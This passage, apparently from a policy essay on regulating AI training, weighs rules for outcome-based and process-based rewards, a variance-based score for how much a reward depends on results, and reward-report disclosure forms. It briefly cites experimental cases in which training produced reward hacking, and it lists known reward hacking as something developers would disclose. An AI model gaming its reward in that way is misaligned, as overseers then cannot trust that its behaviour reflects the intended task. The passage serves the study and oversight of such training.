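In the first row, the software compares the model's decision with a label fixed in advance, so the reward for the decision does not depend on its consequences. The hacking arises because training also credits the earlier summary. A rule that required both features would restrict none of the four cases, including the two that produced hacking. A rule that required either feature would restrict both hacking cases, but also the calculated approval in the puzzle. Four cases from one set of experiments can't establish a general pattern, but they show that requiring both features can fail badly.

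Even the "either" version would allow the last stage of Nemotron's training. Adding a label-origin test that traces grades through teachers would prohibit that stage, but the rule would then cover nearly all current training of reasoning models. It would come close to banning reinforcement learning on anything except short steps graded by people or fixed rules.

It may be easier to define a small permitted class than to define outcome-based rewards. For example, a safe harbour could cover a reward if the grader sees only the proposed action and what came before it, the reward gives no credit to earlier actions, each action stays below a limit on text and computation, and no grader or teacher learned from results in the same kind of task. A developer claiming the safe harbour would have to prove all four conditions. Everyone else would follow the general rules, and no regulator would need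 to decide whether R1's format reward is process-based. The last condition would be the hardest to prove, and a grader could still forecast consequences from general knowledge.

### A graded scale

A regulator could also replace the two classes with a score for how much a reward depends on final results. The obvious method is to add up the weights that the developer's formula gives to those results. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, gives a weight of 0.5 to a content rubric, 0.2 to format, 0.2 to citations and 0.1 to the use of search. If the regulator treated only the content score as the outcome, this reward would be 50% outcome-based.

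Weights in a reward formula can be misleading because GRPO responds only to differences in reward between responses in the same group. Suppose R1-Zero writes 16 responses to a problem, all in the right format, and four have the right answer. If accuracy and format each earn 1, the right responses earn 2, the wrong ones earn 1, and the mean is 1.25, so the differences from the mean are +0.75 and −0.25. Without the format reward, the responses would earn 1 and 0, the mean would be 0.25, and the differences would be the same. The format reward therefore has no effect on this update, even though it makes up half of the maximum reward.

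A better score would measure how much each part contributes to the differences within a group. In the research-report example, suppose the format and search scores are the same for every report, the content scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the citation scores have one of 0.3. Multiplying these standard deviations by the weights gives 0.05 for content and 0.06 for citations. If the two scores are uncorrelated, citations account for 0.0036 of a total variance of 0.0061, or 59%, even though their weight is less than half that of content.

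This score can change during training, and so can the formula. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Kimi K2.5's developer rewarded the model for directing several sub-agents. The reward combined success at the task with bonuses for working in parallel and for having every sub-agent finish. The developer gradually reduced both bonuses' weights to zero, so the reward started as a mixture and ended as a pure outcome reward. Rewards can also vary between attempts. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), software sends each attempt to fixed checks, a rubric or both, depending on information attached to the task.

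A graded scale could describe such runs by reporting the average and maximum over training. Its numbers would still depend on how credit is divided between parts of the reward that are correlated or multiplied together. For example, NVIDIA reduced the reward of one Nemotron teacher by up to 5% when a correct answer came after long reasoning, so the effect of length depended on the answer being right. If legal duties depended on the scale, it would also need a cut-off, and developers would aim just below it. For these reasons, the scale suits disclosure better than prohibition. Even a precise score would measure only how much of the reward comes from results. Two runs could both score 100% even if one trains a model to answer science questions and the other trains a model to work with tools for two hours.

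### Reward Reports

Disclosure needs a standard form, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that developers keep up to date as they change a system. Its six sections cover basic details, the goals of optimisation, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The paper provides examples for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and the game-playing program MuZero.

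Several questions cover problems that a reward label would miss. Developers must list measures they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, such as benchmark accuracy when it is used to choose checkpoints. They must also say whether they reweight, filter or discard data, how they set the weights of different reward terms, and what reward hacking they know about. A changelog records each update and the reason for it. For R1, the developer would have to disclose the 600,000 filtered solutions and the problems with the helpfulness model.

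The form would need changes before a regulator could use it to classify rewards. It has a question about the planning horizon, but when Gilbert and colleagues apply their terms to language models, they use "time horizon" to mean how much earlier conversation a model can read. That can differ greatly from how far back a reward assigns credit. The form also has no specific questions about what each grader could see, how developers trained any language-model judge, or where episodes begin and end. Gilbert and colleagues designed it mainly to track how systems change after release, so it would have to cover teachers and abandoned training runs explicitly.

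A completed form is only as reliable as the developer's answers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes adding reward reports to existing conformity assessments, and eventually using them to certify systems for particular uses. An assessor could then compare the form with a sample of the training records. For R1, the assessor might recompute the rewards for a few hundred responses and check that the preference models affected only the last 400 steps. To check how DeepSeek chose those 400 steps, the assessor would need DeepSeek's records of the runs it abandoned.
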